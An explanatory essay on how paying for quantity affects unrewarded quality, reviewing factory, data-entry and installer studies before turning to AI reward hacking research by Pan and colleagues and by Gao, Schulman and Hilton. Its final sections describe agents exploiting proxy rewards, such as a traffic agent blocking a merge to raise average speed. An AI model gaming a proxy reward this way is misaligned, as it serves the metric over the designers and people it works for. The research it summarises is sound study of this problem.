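A session normally took three days. On the first day, the workers did their jobs as usual, providing a baseline. The researchers then randomly picked half the workers to receive a letter offering a bonus, while the other half received a letter with no bonus offer. The next day the two halves swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker's output with the bonus to her own output without it.

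In one session at Jiali, the bonus letter thanked the worker for her "unceasing hard work" and offered her 0.2 yuan for every unit above 700 in an hour, for that day only. In the letter's example, a worker who made 720 units and had three minutes of break counted as working at 758 units an hour and earned 11.6 yuan. The other letter contained only the thanks.

The researchers wanted a target that an average worker could reach only by trying hard. They set it on average 24 per cent above mean baseline output, a level that workers had reached in about 12 per cent of baseline hours. Bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay. In a session where an average worker earned 60 to 65 yuan a day, the average bonus was 25 yuan and the highest was 111.

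### Output and defects

In their May 2015 draft, Hong and colleagues report that, compared with the letter-only round, the bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent across all workers. Among workers on flat pay, output rose by 29.0 per cent and the defect rate by 97.0 per cent. Workers already on piece rates produced 3.7 per cent more, with no statistically significant change in defects.

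The plain averages are easier to judge:

| | Baseline | Letter only | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat pay** | | | |
| Units per hour | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| Defects per 1,000 chances | 19.0 | 23.7 | 31.6 |
| Hours reaching the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| **Piece rate** | | | |
| Units per hour | 568.1 | 575.5 | 594.7 |
| Defects per 1,000 chances | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Hours reaching the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

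Workers on flat pay made about 32 mistakes per thousand chances with the bonus, compared with 24 with the letter alone and 19 at the start. So quality did degrade, in that it ended below its starting level. But the average defect rate was only about a third higher than in the letter-only round, far from 97 per cent.

The difference comes from the statistical method. Hong and colleagues estimate the change in the logarithm of each worker's hourly defect rate and read a coefficient of 0.97 as 97 per cent. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they first add one ten-millionth to every rate. As a result, going from no defects to a rate of 2 per cent raises the logarithm by 12.2, while going from 2 to 4 per cent raises it by only 0.7. If the bonus had merely moved six in every hundred hours from no defects to a rate of 2 per cent, the coefficient would have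 been 0.73, about the same as the 72.4 per cent reported for all workers, but the average defect rate would have risen by 0.12 percentage points.

Hong and colleagues say that their results hold when they change the size of the added number, and that the raw defect rate gives qualitatively similar results. The direction of the effect under flat pay therefore looks fairly secure, but the headline percentages don't reliably show its size. The direction is less clear in a simple comparison of averages across all workers, where the difference between the bonus and letter-only rounds just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Hourly defect rates also varied widely. Under flat pay with the bonus, they had a mean of 3.2% and a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, so a minority of very bad hours probably accounts for much of the average.

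The employers may still have come out ahead, since Hong and colleagues find that output net of defects rose. Suppose, for illustration, that each item offers five chances for a mistake and never has more than one. At the average rates in the table, a flat-pay worker would make about 79 good items and 11 faulty ones an hour with the letter alone, and about 99 good and 19 faulty with the bonus. A firm that can fix or discard faulty items cheaply would welcome this change, but one whose customers rely on its alarms might not.

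The experiment doesn't show whether the workers chose to take less care or made more mistakes because they were working faster. The multitask model allows for both. As Hong and colleagues point out, it makes the same predictions whether effort on quantity directly lowers quality or effort on each makes effort on the other harder.

### The workers already on piece rates

Hong and colleagues suggest that the bonus had little effect on piece-rate workers because they were already working near their limit, while workers on flat pay had plenty of spare capacity. They call this interpretation speculative, but it fits how often each group reached the target. With the bonus on offer, flat-pay workers reached it in 87.1 per cent of hours and piece-rate workers in only 30.5 per cent.

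The weak response to such a large bonus also suggests that workers couldn't easily speed up. In the session at Jiali, workers on piece rates earned 60 to 65 yuan a day and produced about 500 units an hour, so their normal pay was roughly 0.02 yuan per unit. The bonus was about fifteen times that, at 0.3 yuan for each unit above the target. But it paid nothing below the target, so workers who thought the target was out of reach had no new reason to hurry. This may explain part of the weak response, although Hong and colleagues got qualitatively the same results when they left out workers who never reached the target.

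Another possibility is that quality at Jiali and Heyu had already fallen before the study began. The multitask model predicts that workers on piece rates take less care than they would on a fixed wage. Piece-rate workers made fewer mistakes at baseline than flat-pay workers did (1.3 per thousand chances, compared with 19), but the two groups did different jobs, and it may simply be harder to wedge a clock component wrongly than to pack a clock wrongly. A rate of 1.3 could be twice what the same workers would have managed on a fixed wage. The study can't settle this because it has no defect rates for the same task under both kinds of base pay. But quality is unlikely to have been as low as it could go, since workers who made so few mistakes had plenty of room to get worse.

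A simpler explanation for the steady defect rate is that these workers hardly sped up. Under flat pay, each 1 per cent of extra output went with about 1.7 per cent more defects. At that rate, a 3.7 per cent rise in output would have raised the piece-rate workers' defect rate by about 6 per cent, from 1.23 to 1.31 per thousand chances. A study of 62 workers could easily miss such a small change. The estimate for the piece-rate workers is 3.8 per cent more defects for each 1 per cent of extra output. That would be a worse trade-off than under flat pay, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either 1.7 or zero. The lack of a significant change is therefore weak evidence that piece-rate workers protect quality when they are paid to go faster.

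The contrast between the groups may not be due to base pay, because the researchers randomised the bonus but not the base pay. Of the 62 piece-rate workers, 52 wedged clock components at Jiali, a job that nobody on flat pay did. Hong and colleagues argue that factories choose a pay scheme to suit their main products, and that people in low-skilled supporting jobs are unlikely to have picked an employer for its pay scheme. This makes it less likely that the groups contained different kinds of people, but their tasks still differed. Bartel (2017), in *Multitasking at work*, takes the contrast as a sign that results about new incentives are difficult to generalise. That seems right whether base pay or the task caused the contrast.

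### More output without more pay

Flat-pay workers produced 50.1 per cent more in the bonus round than at baseline, but not all of that increase can be attributed to the bonus, because their output also rose by 21.1 per cent in the letter-only round, when they received thanks and no extra money. Across all workers, output rose by 9.4 per cent in the letter-only round, or 8.6 per cent after adjusting for the hour of the shift. Almost all of that rise came from flat-pay workers, as the piece-rate workers' rise of 1.2 per cent was not statistically significant.

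Hong and colleagues call this a Hawthorne-type effect. The name comes from a factory near Chicago where early experiments supposedly showed that workers do more when someone pays attention to them, although later analysis of the original data did not support this. In Fujian, the effect lasted the whole round, with output 8.6 per cent above baseline in the first half and 10.2 per cent in the second.

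So about two fifths of the apparent effect of the bonus on flat-pay workers' output also appeared without a bonus. The mathematics runs with random rewards are a similar reason not to credit a whole gain to the reward. Even the remaining 29.0 per cent may not be entirely due to money, because the bonus letter also gave workers a target and told them that they had been chosen for a programme and that someone would count their output every hour.

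It is also uncertain whether the thank-you letter caused the rise in the letter-only round, because every worker received one of the two letters after the baseline, so the study has no comparison group without a letter. A steady upward trend looks unlikely, because workers who got the thank-you letter on the last day improved no more than those who got it a day earlier (8.2 against 9.1 per cent).

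The effect of the bonus depended heavily on the order of the rounds, though. On the first day after the baseline, flat-pay workers produced 34.7 per cent more than baseline with the bonus and 21.6 per cent more with the letter alone, a gap of 13 points. The next day, after the groups had swapped, the figures were 62.2 and 16.4 per cent, a gap of 46 points. Perhaps the workers who got the bonus second had heard about it from colleagues and planned for it, or an extra day of practice helped. If the experiment had stopped after one day of bonuses, the estimated effect of pay would have been less than half as large.

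It is also unclear whether the extra output in the letter-only round lowered quality. In the regression on logarithms, flat-pay workers' defect rate was almost the same as at baseline. Hong and colleagues infer that workers can speed up without making more mistakes when they have no incentive to neglect quality. The plain average, however, rose from 19.0 to 23.7 defects per thousand chances. The two measures can disagree because the logarithm is very sensitive to whether an hour was flawless, while the average depends heavily on the worst hours. Workers also produced much less in this round than with the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have reached the higher speed without losing quality.

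### From the drafts to the published article

In a working paper of December 2013, Hong and colleagues measured their headline figures against the baseline. They reported that the bonus raised output by 25.6 per cent and defects by 61.3 per cent overall. Among workers on flat pay, output rose by 50.1 per cent and defects by 97.2 per cent. Among those on piece rates, output rose by 4.9 per cent. The 2015 draft has the same records and the same estimates against baseline, but its headline figures subtract the change in the letter-only round. This lowers every output figure. It raises the overall defect figure from 61.3 to 72.4 per cent, because the estimated defect rate in the letter-only round was 11.1 per cent below baseline. That dip was not statistically significant, so the larger figure isn't evidence of a larger effect.

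Hong and colleagues narrowed their claims over time. In the abstracts of 2013 and 2015, they claimed sharp evidence that workers in general trade quality for quantity. In the abstract of a 2017 draft, they claimed sharp evidence only for workers on flat pay. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed article, published in the *International Economic Review* in 2018, they say that workers trade quality for quantity but that the effect is statistically significant only under flat pay.

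That abstract gives no percentages, but it still reports that quality fell under flat pay and that there was no significant effect under piece rates. The figures of 16.2, 72.4, 29.0, 97.0 and 3.7 per cent come from the 2015 draft, and anyone who quotes them should say so. The overall figure of 72.4 per cent is the least useful, because it averages a group with a clear rise in defects and a group without one.

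### A one-day bonus for simple work

The experiment shows that rewarding quantity can lower an unrewarded quality in an ordinary workplace within a day. But Hong and colleagues deliberately chose conditions close to those of the model: checks were light, mistakes could not be traced to individual workers, and workers expected the bonus to be a one-off. The study is therefore a good test of whether the predicted fall can happen, but a poor guide to how often it does.

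Each worker had the bonus for only six to eight hours. Over several months, workers might find more shortcuts, and quality would fall further. Practice might instead make the faster pace easier to keep up, or complaints about faulty clocks might lead the factory to check more closely. The five firms were all in one part of one province. The tasks were supporting jobs that needed little training, where quality mostly means avoiding slips. A translator's accuracy also depends on knowledge and judgement, which a day of hurrying might affect differently.

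Hong and colleagues advise employers who can't easily pay for quality to at least observe it, and perhaps to publish what they find. The advice is plausible, but it rests on comparisons with other studies in which workers knew someone could see the quality of their work. The inspections in Fujian were secret in every round, so the experiment can't show how well the workers would have kept up quality if they had known about them.

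## Data-entry workers, and piece rates that did not lower quality

In the Fujian factories, nobody could trace a fault to the worker who made it, and a bonus for speed lowered quality. An employer who can trace at least some mistakes can penalize workers for them. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, tried this with students who typed up survey questionnaires in Shenzhen, China. A local IT company ran the job as an internship, and the interns didn't know that changes in their conditions were part of an experiment. Another firm had already typed the same questionnaires and checked them twice, so a computer could compare the interns' entries with the correct ones and count every mistake, including those no supervisor had looked for.

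### Two rates of checking

More than 200 students applied for 60 places. The researchers drew lots to decide whom to hire, then drew lots again to assign them to morning or afternoon shifts of three and a half hours. After three days of training, the experiment ran for 17 working days, and 59 interns finished it.

Each day, supervisors checked the work of a random half of the morning interns but only a tenth of the afternoon interns. The interns didn't know that the checking rates differed. For the first seven days they earned a flat 50 yuan a day. If a check found mistakes or too little output, the intern got a reprimand and a bad mark on file, but the same pay. For the last ten days they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, and an intern whose check found mistakes lost a share of the day's pay equal to 1.5 times the error rate.

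For example, an intern who completed 50 questionnaires with errors in 4 per cent of the entries earned 60 yuan if nobody checked the work and 56.4 yuan if somebody did. Halving the error rate would have saved 1.8 yuan on a day with a check, or an average of 0.9 yuan a day at the morning rate of checking and 0.18 yuan at the afternoon rate. Completing one more questionnaire paid 1.2 yuan, which was more than either average. So even the interns who were checked more often had little financial reason to be careful.

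| | Flat pay | Piece rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% chance of a check** | | | |
| Words typed per day | 14,200 | 15,900 | +1,700 |
| Errors per 100 words | 3.54 | 3.69 | +0.15 |
| **50% chance of a check** | | | |
| Words typed per day | 11,300 | 12,200 | +900 |
| Errors per 100 words | 3.54 | 3.37 | −0.17 |

Under the piece rate, the loosely checked interns typed 12 per cent more and made slightly more mistakes per word, while the closely checked interns typed 8 per cent more and made slightly fewer. Comparing each intern only with himself or herself gives similar results, with error rates up by 0.15 points in the loosely checked group and down by 0.12 in the closely checked group.

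Heywood and colleagues conclude that the closely checked interns improved in both quantity and quality, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the two groups responded differently. In the comparison of averages, neither change in the closely checked group is statistically significant by itself, but there is a significant gap of 0.32 points between the two groups' changes in error rate.

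Everyone moved to the piece rate on the same day, so the closely checked group could have improved partly because they had more practice typing questionnaires by then. Practice is less likely to explain the extra mistakes in the loosely checked group, though boredom might explain them.

Another difficulty is that the rate of checking varied with the time of day. This matters most for the flat-pay period, when the morning interns typed 2,900 fewer words a day than the afternoon interns and made mistakes at the same rate. Heywood and colleagues suggest that checks that did not affect pay demotivated the morning interns. But students may type more slowly at half past eight in the morning regardless of checking.

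Under the piece rate, the closely checked interns each made about 176 fewer mistakes a day than the loosely checked ones, but they also typed about 3,500 fewer correct words. If checking caused the whole difference in speed, it greatly reduced output relative to the number of mistakes it prevented.

### How a fine puts quality back into the reward

In Heywood and colleagues' model, a worker on the piece rate divides effort between quantity, $e_1$, and quality, $e_2$, to get as much as possible of

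$$wN(1 - mfE) - C(e_1, e_2) - G(E)$$

Here $w$ is the pay per questionnaire, $N$ is the number completed, $E$ is the error rate, $m$ is the chance of a check, and $f$ is the size of the fine (1.5 in Shenzhen). $C$ is the cost of effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and $G$ is the guilt the worker feels about mistakes. The best amount of care satisfies

$$C_2 = -(wNmf + G')\,E'$$

The left side is the cost of taking a little more care. $E'$ is the resulting change in the error rate, which is negative, so the right side is the benefit of avoiding fines and guilt. If nobody checks, $m$ is zero and only guilt is left, so the reward leaves out accuracy. With any checking, accuracy is part of the reward, and its weight grows with $m$ and $f$. The loosely checked interns therefore had a reward that gave accuracy a small weight, which is a different fault from leaving it out.

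The paper proves that a large enough expected fine makes a worker take more care under the piece rate than under flat pay. But the proof assumes that taking care is equally hard at any working speed. If it is harder at higher speeds, the expected fine must also be large enough to offset the added difficulty.

The quadratic example from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives an idea of how large the expected fine has to be to keep quality from falling. The worker had a piece rate of 3, and the two kinds of effort competed with a strength of $c = 0.5$. If each extra unit of quality effort also saves the worker an expected fine of $p$, the best change in quality effort is $(p - 3c)/(1 - c^2)$.

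| Expected fine avoided, $p$ | Change in quantity effort | Change in quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.4 | +3.7 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | +3.0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | +2.7 | +0.7 |

Quality holds steady when $p$ is half the piece rate, because $c$ is 0.5. Raising $p$ from 0.4 to 2.0 multiplies the expected fine by five, the same increase as raising the chance of a check from 10 to 50 per cent. Quality effort then rises instead of falling, and quantity effort rises less than it would have at 0.4. The Shenzhen results show the same pattern.

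A checking rate of 10 per cent was too low and 50 per cent was enough, but the experiment tested no rates in between. A straight line between the two results puts the break-even rate at about 29 per cent. A regression in the paper, based on how often supervisors actually checked each intern, gives the same figure, although it uses the same data. The figure applies only to this job and this fine. In the model, a fine three times as large would have the same effect with a third as many checks, but this assumes that workers give a small chance of being checked its full weight.

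The sums were small, which is a reason to doubt that the interns were responding only to money. A reprimand may be easier to ignore when it costs nothing, and a fine of a few yuan may bother people more than one would expect from its size.

### Interns who found the work meaningful

The researchers also asked the interns to rate how meaningful they found the job, from 0 to 4. The average was 3.4, which is high for typing up questionnaires, but the researchers had told the interns that the survey was part of an important social research project. Each extra point was associated with 0.18 fewer errors per 100 words and about 700 more words a day, after controlling for the pay scheme, the checking, and the intern's sex, age and field of study. The difference in errors was about as large as the one the piece rate made in the closely checked group.

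Interns who thought internships were hard to find also made fewer mistakes and typed more, though the evidence that they typed more is weaker. Interns who had expected higher pay typed more but made more mistakes.

These are correlations, and interns who type quickly and accurately may call the work meaningful because they enjoy being good at it. Heywood and colleagues also found no significant difference between the piece rate's effect on interns who found the work meaningful and its effect on the others. The interns who found it meaningful did better work under both pay schemes, but this doesn't show that a sense of meaning protects quality when pay starts to depend on quantity.

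The study compares two imaginary interns. One is committed: she finds the job meaningful, thinks internships are scarce and expects low pay. The other is the opposite in all three respects. With loose checking, the committed intern makes far fewer mistakes than the uncommitted one, but with close checking the difference is much smaller. An employer could therefore spend money on choosing people carefully or on checking their work, and would gain less from either if it already did the other. At the end of the study, 77 per cent of all the interns said they preferred the piece rate to flat pay, but those in the closely checked group were 13 percentage points less likely to, other things being equal.

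### Windshields and trees

Businesses commonly make workers pay for bad work. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States. The company moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Installers then earned about $20 per window on average and were guaranteed at least about $11 an hour. The company's records covered 3,707 installers over 19 months.

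Lazear found that output per installer rose by about 36 per cent, after adjusting for the time of year and the general trend. Individual installers fitted about 20 per cent more windows than before. The rest of the gain came from changes in who worked there, as productive installers became more likely to stay. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Lazear, 2000) puts the total gain at 44 per cent.

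Installers had a reason to fit windshields carefully even when in a hurry, because a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon and the company knows who fitted it. Under one arrangement, that installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take another paid job. Under another, the company gave the repair to a randomly chosen installer at the same shop, who did it without pay. The installers knew whose work they were redoing, and they pressed colleagues who caused too many repairs to improve or leave.

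*Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) lists Safelite among the cases where quality was comparable under a piece rate and flat pay, and notes that the installers knew about the penalties. The penalty was much harsher than the one in Shenzhen, since an installer who did a bad job had to pay for the glass and lost time that could have gone to another job. But it gave installers no incentive to maintain qualities that don't show up in broken glass, such as politeness to the car's owner.

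Safelite didn't choose at random which installers to move first, so other changes at the company could have affected the figures. Shearer (2004) avoided this problem in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* by running an experiment at a tree-planting firm. Planters produced 20 per cent more on piece rates than on fixed wages, and Shearer estimated that the gain under other planting conditions would be at least 21.7 per cent. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues count this as another case where quality was comparable.

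The reason piece rates did not lower quality in tree planting is less clear. In a tree-thinning experiment described by Heywood and colleagues, Shi (2010) also found that a piece rate raised output without lowering quality. The employer inspected a sample of trees and made workers redo any that fell short. A similar rule could explain the planting result, but something must have varied within the trade, because Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that an earlier study by Paarsch and Shearer, based on a firm's payroll records, found that planters did trade quality for quantity.

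### Envelope packers who made fewer mistakes

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with no fine. Through a temporary employment agency in Chicago, they hired people for two days to prepare fundraising letters for a charity. Workers matched each letter with its address label, put in the right enclosures, and then looked up the address in a long list so that no household got two letters. The 35 workers on flat pay earned $9 an hour, and the 31 on piece rates earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope.

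| | Flat pay | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per envelope | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Other packing errors per envelope | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Recording errors per envelope | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Critical errors are those that make a donation almost impossible, such as sending Mr Smith's letter to Mr Jones. The piece rate appears to have cut them by nine tenths, but the size of that drop is doubtful because the figures for flat pay (a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.17) are about what would result if one worker out of 35 spoiled nearly every envelope and the others spoiled none. The difference in recording errors is more reliable, since it stayed large and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the day and for workers' age, sex, race and education. Looking up addresses was slow, dull work that anyone who could read could do correctly,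 so these errors mostly reflect how much care people took.

This result is a puzzle for Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since the workers were paid by the envelope and could obviously have worked faster by taking less care. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the workers inferred from the pay scheme that an employer who counted each person's envelopes could probably check them too. The workers didn't know how closely anyone would look, so they took more care.

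The researchers tested this idea in a laboratory game with students. In each round, a manager paid a worker either a flat wage or a piece rate, and the worker chose a level of 1 or 2 for quantity and for quality. A quarter of the managers always detected low quality, which cost the worker a fine. The rest never detected it and had to pay a large fee to use a piece rate. Workers couldn't see which type of manager they had.

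Average quality was lower under the piece rate than under flat pay when a computer chose the pay scheme at random (1.2 versus 1.4), but higher when managers chose it (1.8 versus 1.3). Managers who couldn't check quality almost never chose the piece rate, and the workers soon realized this. The game shows that people can reason this way, but its rules tied the ability to count output to the ability to check quality. In an ordinary workplace, an employer may be good at counting output but very bad at checking its quality.

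A simpler explanation is gratitude, since the piece-rate workers earned about $1.60 an hour more than the others. To test this, the researchers gave another group of packers a surprise wage of $18 an hour, double the normal rate. The raise had no clear effect on output or packing errors. Recording errors fell from 0.52 to 0.33 per envelope, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustments. Gratitude could still explain some of the improvement under the piece rate, though probably not most of it.

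Two facts make the result less surprising. First, the workers had been told they could return for the second day only if their first day's work was satisfactory, and they presumably wanted the agency to find them more work. Quality therefore affected their future earnings under both pay schemes. Second, the piece rate didn't make anyone faster. The experiment shows that care can rise when pay depends on quantity, but it is weak evidence about what happens to care when people speed up.

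### What the meta-analyses can add

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 sets of results covering 212,468 people at school, at work and in physical activities. The correlation between intrinsic motivation (doing something for its own sake) and performance ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. When they considered intrinsic motivation and incentives together, intrinsic motivation better predicted quality, while incentives better predicted quantity.

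They also refer to an earlier meta-analysis by Jenkins, Mitra, Gupta and Shaw (1998), which linked financial incentives to better performance, though the link depended on the kind of performance and how pay was tied to it. Shaw and Gupta returned to the subject in *Let the evidence speak again!* (2015), where they argued that incentives work better than they had thought and that the idea that money erodes intrinsic motivation is a myth.

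*The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014), a meta-analysis, found that individual incentives raised performance by 0.32 standard deviations on average across 116 studies. The effect was 0.39 for measures of quality and 0.28 for measures of quantity. These results are evidence against inferring from Cerasoli and colleagues' meta-analysis, published the same year, that incentives do little for quality.

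Neither result establishes what happens to a quality that people aren't paid for. An average effect on quality can combine studies that paid people for quality with studies that paid them for something else. Paying a typist for accuracy should improve her accuracy, but that isn't evidence of how accurately she would type if paid by the page.

A more recent synthesis casts doubt on the size of all these effects. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. They say that no earlier meta-analysis in psychology had made this correction. After the correction, the effect of incentives on performance in field experiments was zero or tiny. In laboratory experiments, the partial correlation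 was 0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.14. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the variation in performance.

Cala and colleagues conclude that the evidence contradicts standard economic models. That seems too strong a conclusion about piece rates, because their sample also covers school grades, blood donations and games, and a near-zero average is compatible with large effects in particular jobs. How to earn more is clearer to windshield installers paid $20 a window than to pupils paid for better grades. Still, the correction is a good reason not to rely on the older averages. It also matters for quality, because an incentive that barely changes how people work is unlikely to make them much less careful.

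### When a piece rate leaves quality alone

Most of the piece rates that did not lower quality also penalized bad work, so they don't contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The Safelite installer paid for his own bad work, and the closely checked intern paid a small fine half the time. In Fujian, by contrast, a careless worker could expect no penalty.

Frequent checks are neither necessary nor sufficient to maintain quality. Safelite could wait for customers to complain, because a broken windshield could be traced to the person who had fitted it. Checks on half the interns' work made no visible difference to accuracy as long as the interns were on flat pay. Quality depends on how much a worker expects to lose from a mistake compared with what he gains by hurrying. The expected loss depends on whether someone will find the mistake, whether they can trace it to him, and what happens then.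 The results from the envelope packers suggest that suspecting a check can be enough, at least for two days, though people who stay in a job longer may find out that nobody checks.

How much people speed up also matters. The envelope packers didn't speed up at all, and the Fujian workers already on piece rates barely did. The installers and planters produced at least 20 per cent more, so they are stronger evidence that quality need not fall.

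Published studies probably make piece rates look safer than they are. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that a researcher needs good data on quality to detect a fall, and that the manager can usually get the same data and pay or punish workers based on them. Quality is most likely to fall where nobody records it. To detect those falls, researchers have to measure more than the employer would, as Hong and colleagues did with their secret inspectors.

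## Simulated controllers trained on incomplete rewards

In a simulation, a program can compute every quality exactly, including the ones the reward leaves out. Pan and colleagues used this advantage in 2022 to investigate reward hacking, which they said people had often observed but nobody had studied systematically. They trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards, called *proxy rewards*, and also computed each agent's true reward.

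The experiments used four simulators. In the first, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, on a road with a merge or a bottleneck. In the second, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during a pandemic, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which it flies a plane along a river full of enemies.

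### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies and sorted them into three types, none of which is called omission. The table regroups them by the faults described earlier. "Harm" means the proxy led to policies with low true reward, and "sudden drop" means the true reward fell sharply at some model size.

| Simulator | What the designer wants | Fault in the proxy | Harm | Sudden drop |
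|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves a quality out** | | | | |
| Pandemic | Good health, a healthy economy, low political cost | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Low total cost to the patient | Counts health risk but not the price of insulin | Yes | No |
| **Gives a quality too little weight** | | | | |
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Short commutes, few lane changes | Lane changes | Yes | Yes |
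| Pandemic | As above | Health | No | No |
| Atari | Long survival, smooth movement | Smooth movement | No | No |
| **Measures too little of the world** | | | | |
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| **Measures something else instead** | | | | |
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
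| Atari | A high game score | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |

Five of the nine proxies did harm, and four of those five produced a sudden drop. Both proxies that omitted a quality were harmful, compared with one of the four that gave a quality the wrong weight. This fits the idea that even a small weight on a quality restrains an agent, but nine cases hand-picked by the researchers are too few to establish a rate. The glucose result also depends on whose wishes count. Its true reward is based on a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and a patient with good insurance might prefer the proxy.

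### A pandemic policy that ignores politics

The pandemic simulator has five levels of restriction. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises the restrictions one level, lowers them one level or leaves them unchanged. The proxy rewards it for keeping people out of intensive care and for keeping restrictions light, as a stand-in for a healthy economy. The proxy leaves out the political cost of the restrictions.

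Smaller networks waited longer before tightening the rules. Larger ones tightened them before an outbreak had grown, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, so they scored very well on the proxy reward. But restrictions that arrive before people can see clear signs of infection may cause unrest, and the larger networks did worse when the reward also counted political harm.

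The reward left out the same quality for every network, but the omission mattered most for networks that were good at acting early. In the summary-writing example, strong optimisation eventually found summary D, which was rare, scored highly and was also clear. Here, only the larger networks found the high-scoring strategy, and it was bad for the omitted quality.

### Larger networks, longer training and finer control

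Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the harmful cases, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward.

The glucose agent's proxy reward was based on a standard medical measure of the risk of dangerous blood-sugar levels. Larger networks reduced that risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. At those prices, an extra ten units a day would cost about $1,170 a year, so the extra insulin would have to prevent nearly one emergency visit a year to pay for itself.

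The researchers tested the effect of training time using the Atari proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward fell as training continued. The table lists this proxy as harmless, so the count of five depends heavily on what the researchers varied.

To test the effect of precision, the researchers rounded the traffic agent's chosen accelerations to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 0.5, for example, an acceleration of 0.7 becomes 0.5. As the steps got finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Better information had a similar but smaller effect. When more random testing gave the pandemic agent more accurate information about infections, its proxy reward hardly changed and its true reward fell slightly.

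Most of these comparisons are between trained agents, so they show that a more capable agent can serve the designer worse than a less capable one, but not that training left the designer worse off than no training. These were small networks trained from scratch, and an untrained network drives and doses at random. The Atari run comes closer to showing degradation because it follows the same agent over time, but even there the decline is from a peak partway through training.

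### Sudden drops

Pan and colleagues use the physics term *phase transition* for a threshold at which a slightly more capable agent behaves in a qualitatively different way and the true reward drops sharply. The clearest case is the traffic proxy that replaces commuting time with average speed. Smaller networks merged their car from a slip road onto the main road, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged.

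Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 cars are on the main road and 2 are on the slip road. If the two merge, all 20 average 50 km/h. If the two stay stopped on the slip road, the other 18 travel at 60 km/h and the average across all 20 is 54 km/h. The proxy, average speed, is 8 per cent higher when the two cars never get onto the main road.

A halfway version of this strategy would probably score badly, since a car that hesitates at the merge holds up traffic. That may be why the change is abrupt. Each network size is also trained separately, so one size can learn to merge and the next can learn to block, with no intermediate stage.

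A designer who tests only small networks sees nothing wrong. Checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated doesn't help much either, because Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in most of their cases, including harmful ones. They conclude that extrapolating from visible trends will miss some reward hacking, and suggest comparing each new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They tried several ways of doing this, and the best one varied by simulator.

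### Rise and fall under a learned reward

Later work on language models examines a related problem with rewards learned from people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human raters by using a large reward model instead. They treated the labels from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

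The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). The starting model scores zero. A little calculus shows that the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and gets back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If the formula holds that far, moderate overshooting costs the principal part of the gain, and only a much longer run leaves the output worse than it was before training.

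Gao and colleagues also tried *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The curve was then $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with different constants, which returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. They chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

The smaller reward models in these experiments were meant to capture everything the gold model rewarded, so the problem is closer to inaccurate measurement than to omission. But random errors alone can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. When answers are chosen for high learned reward, on average half of each gain comes from the true reward, which therefore keeps rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the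 fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. They compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete rewards, because the reward model fails to account for something relevant.

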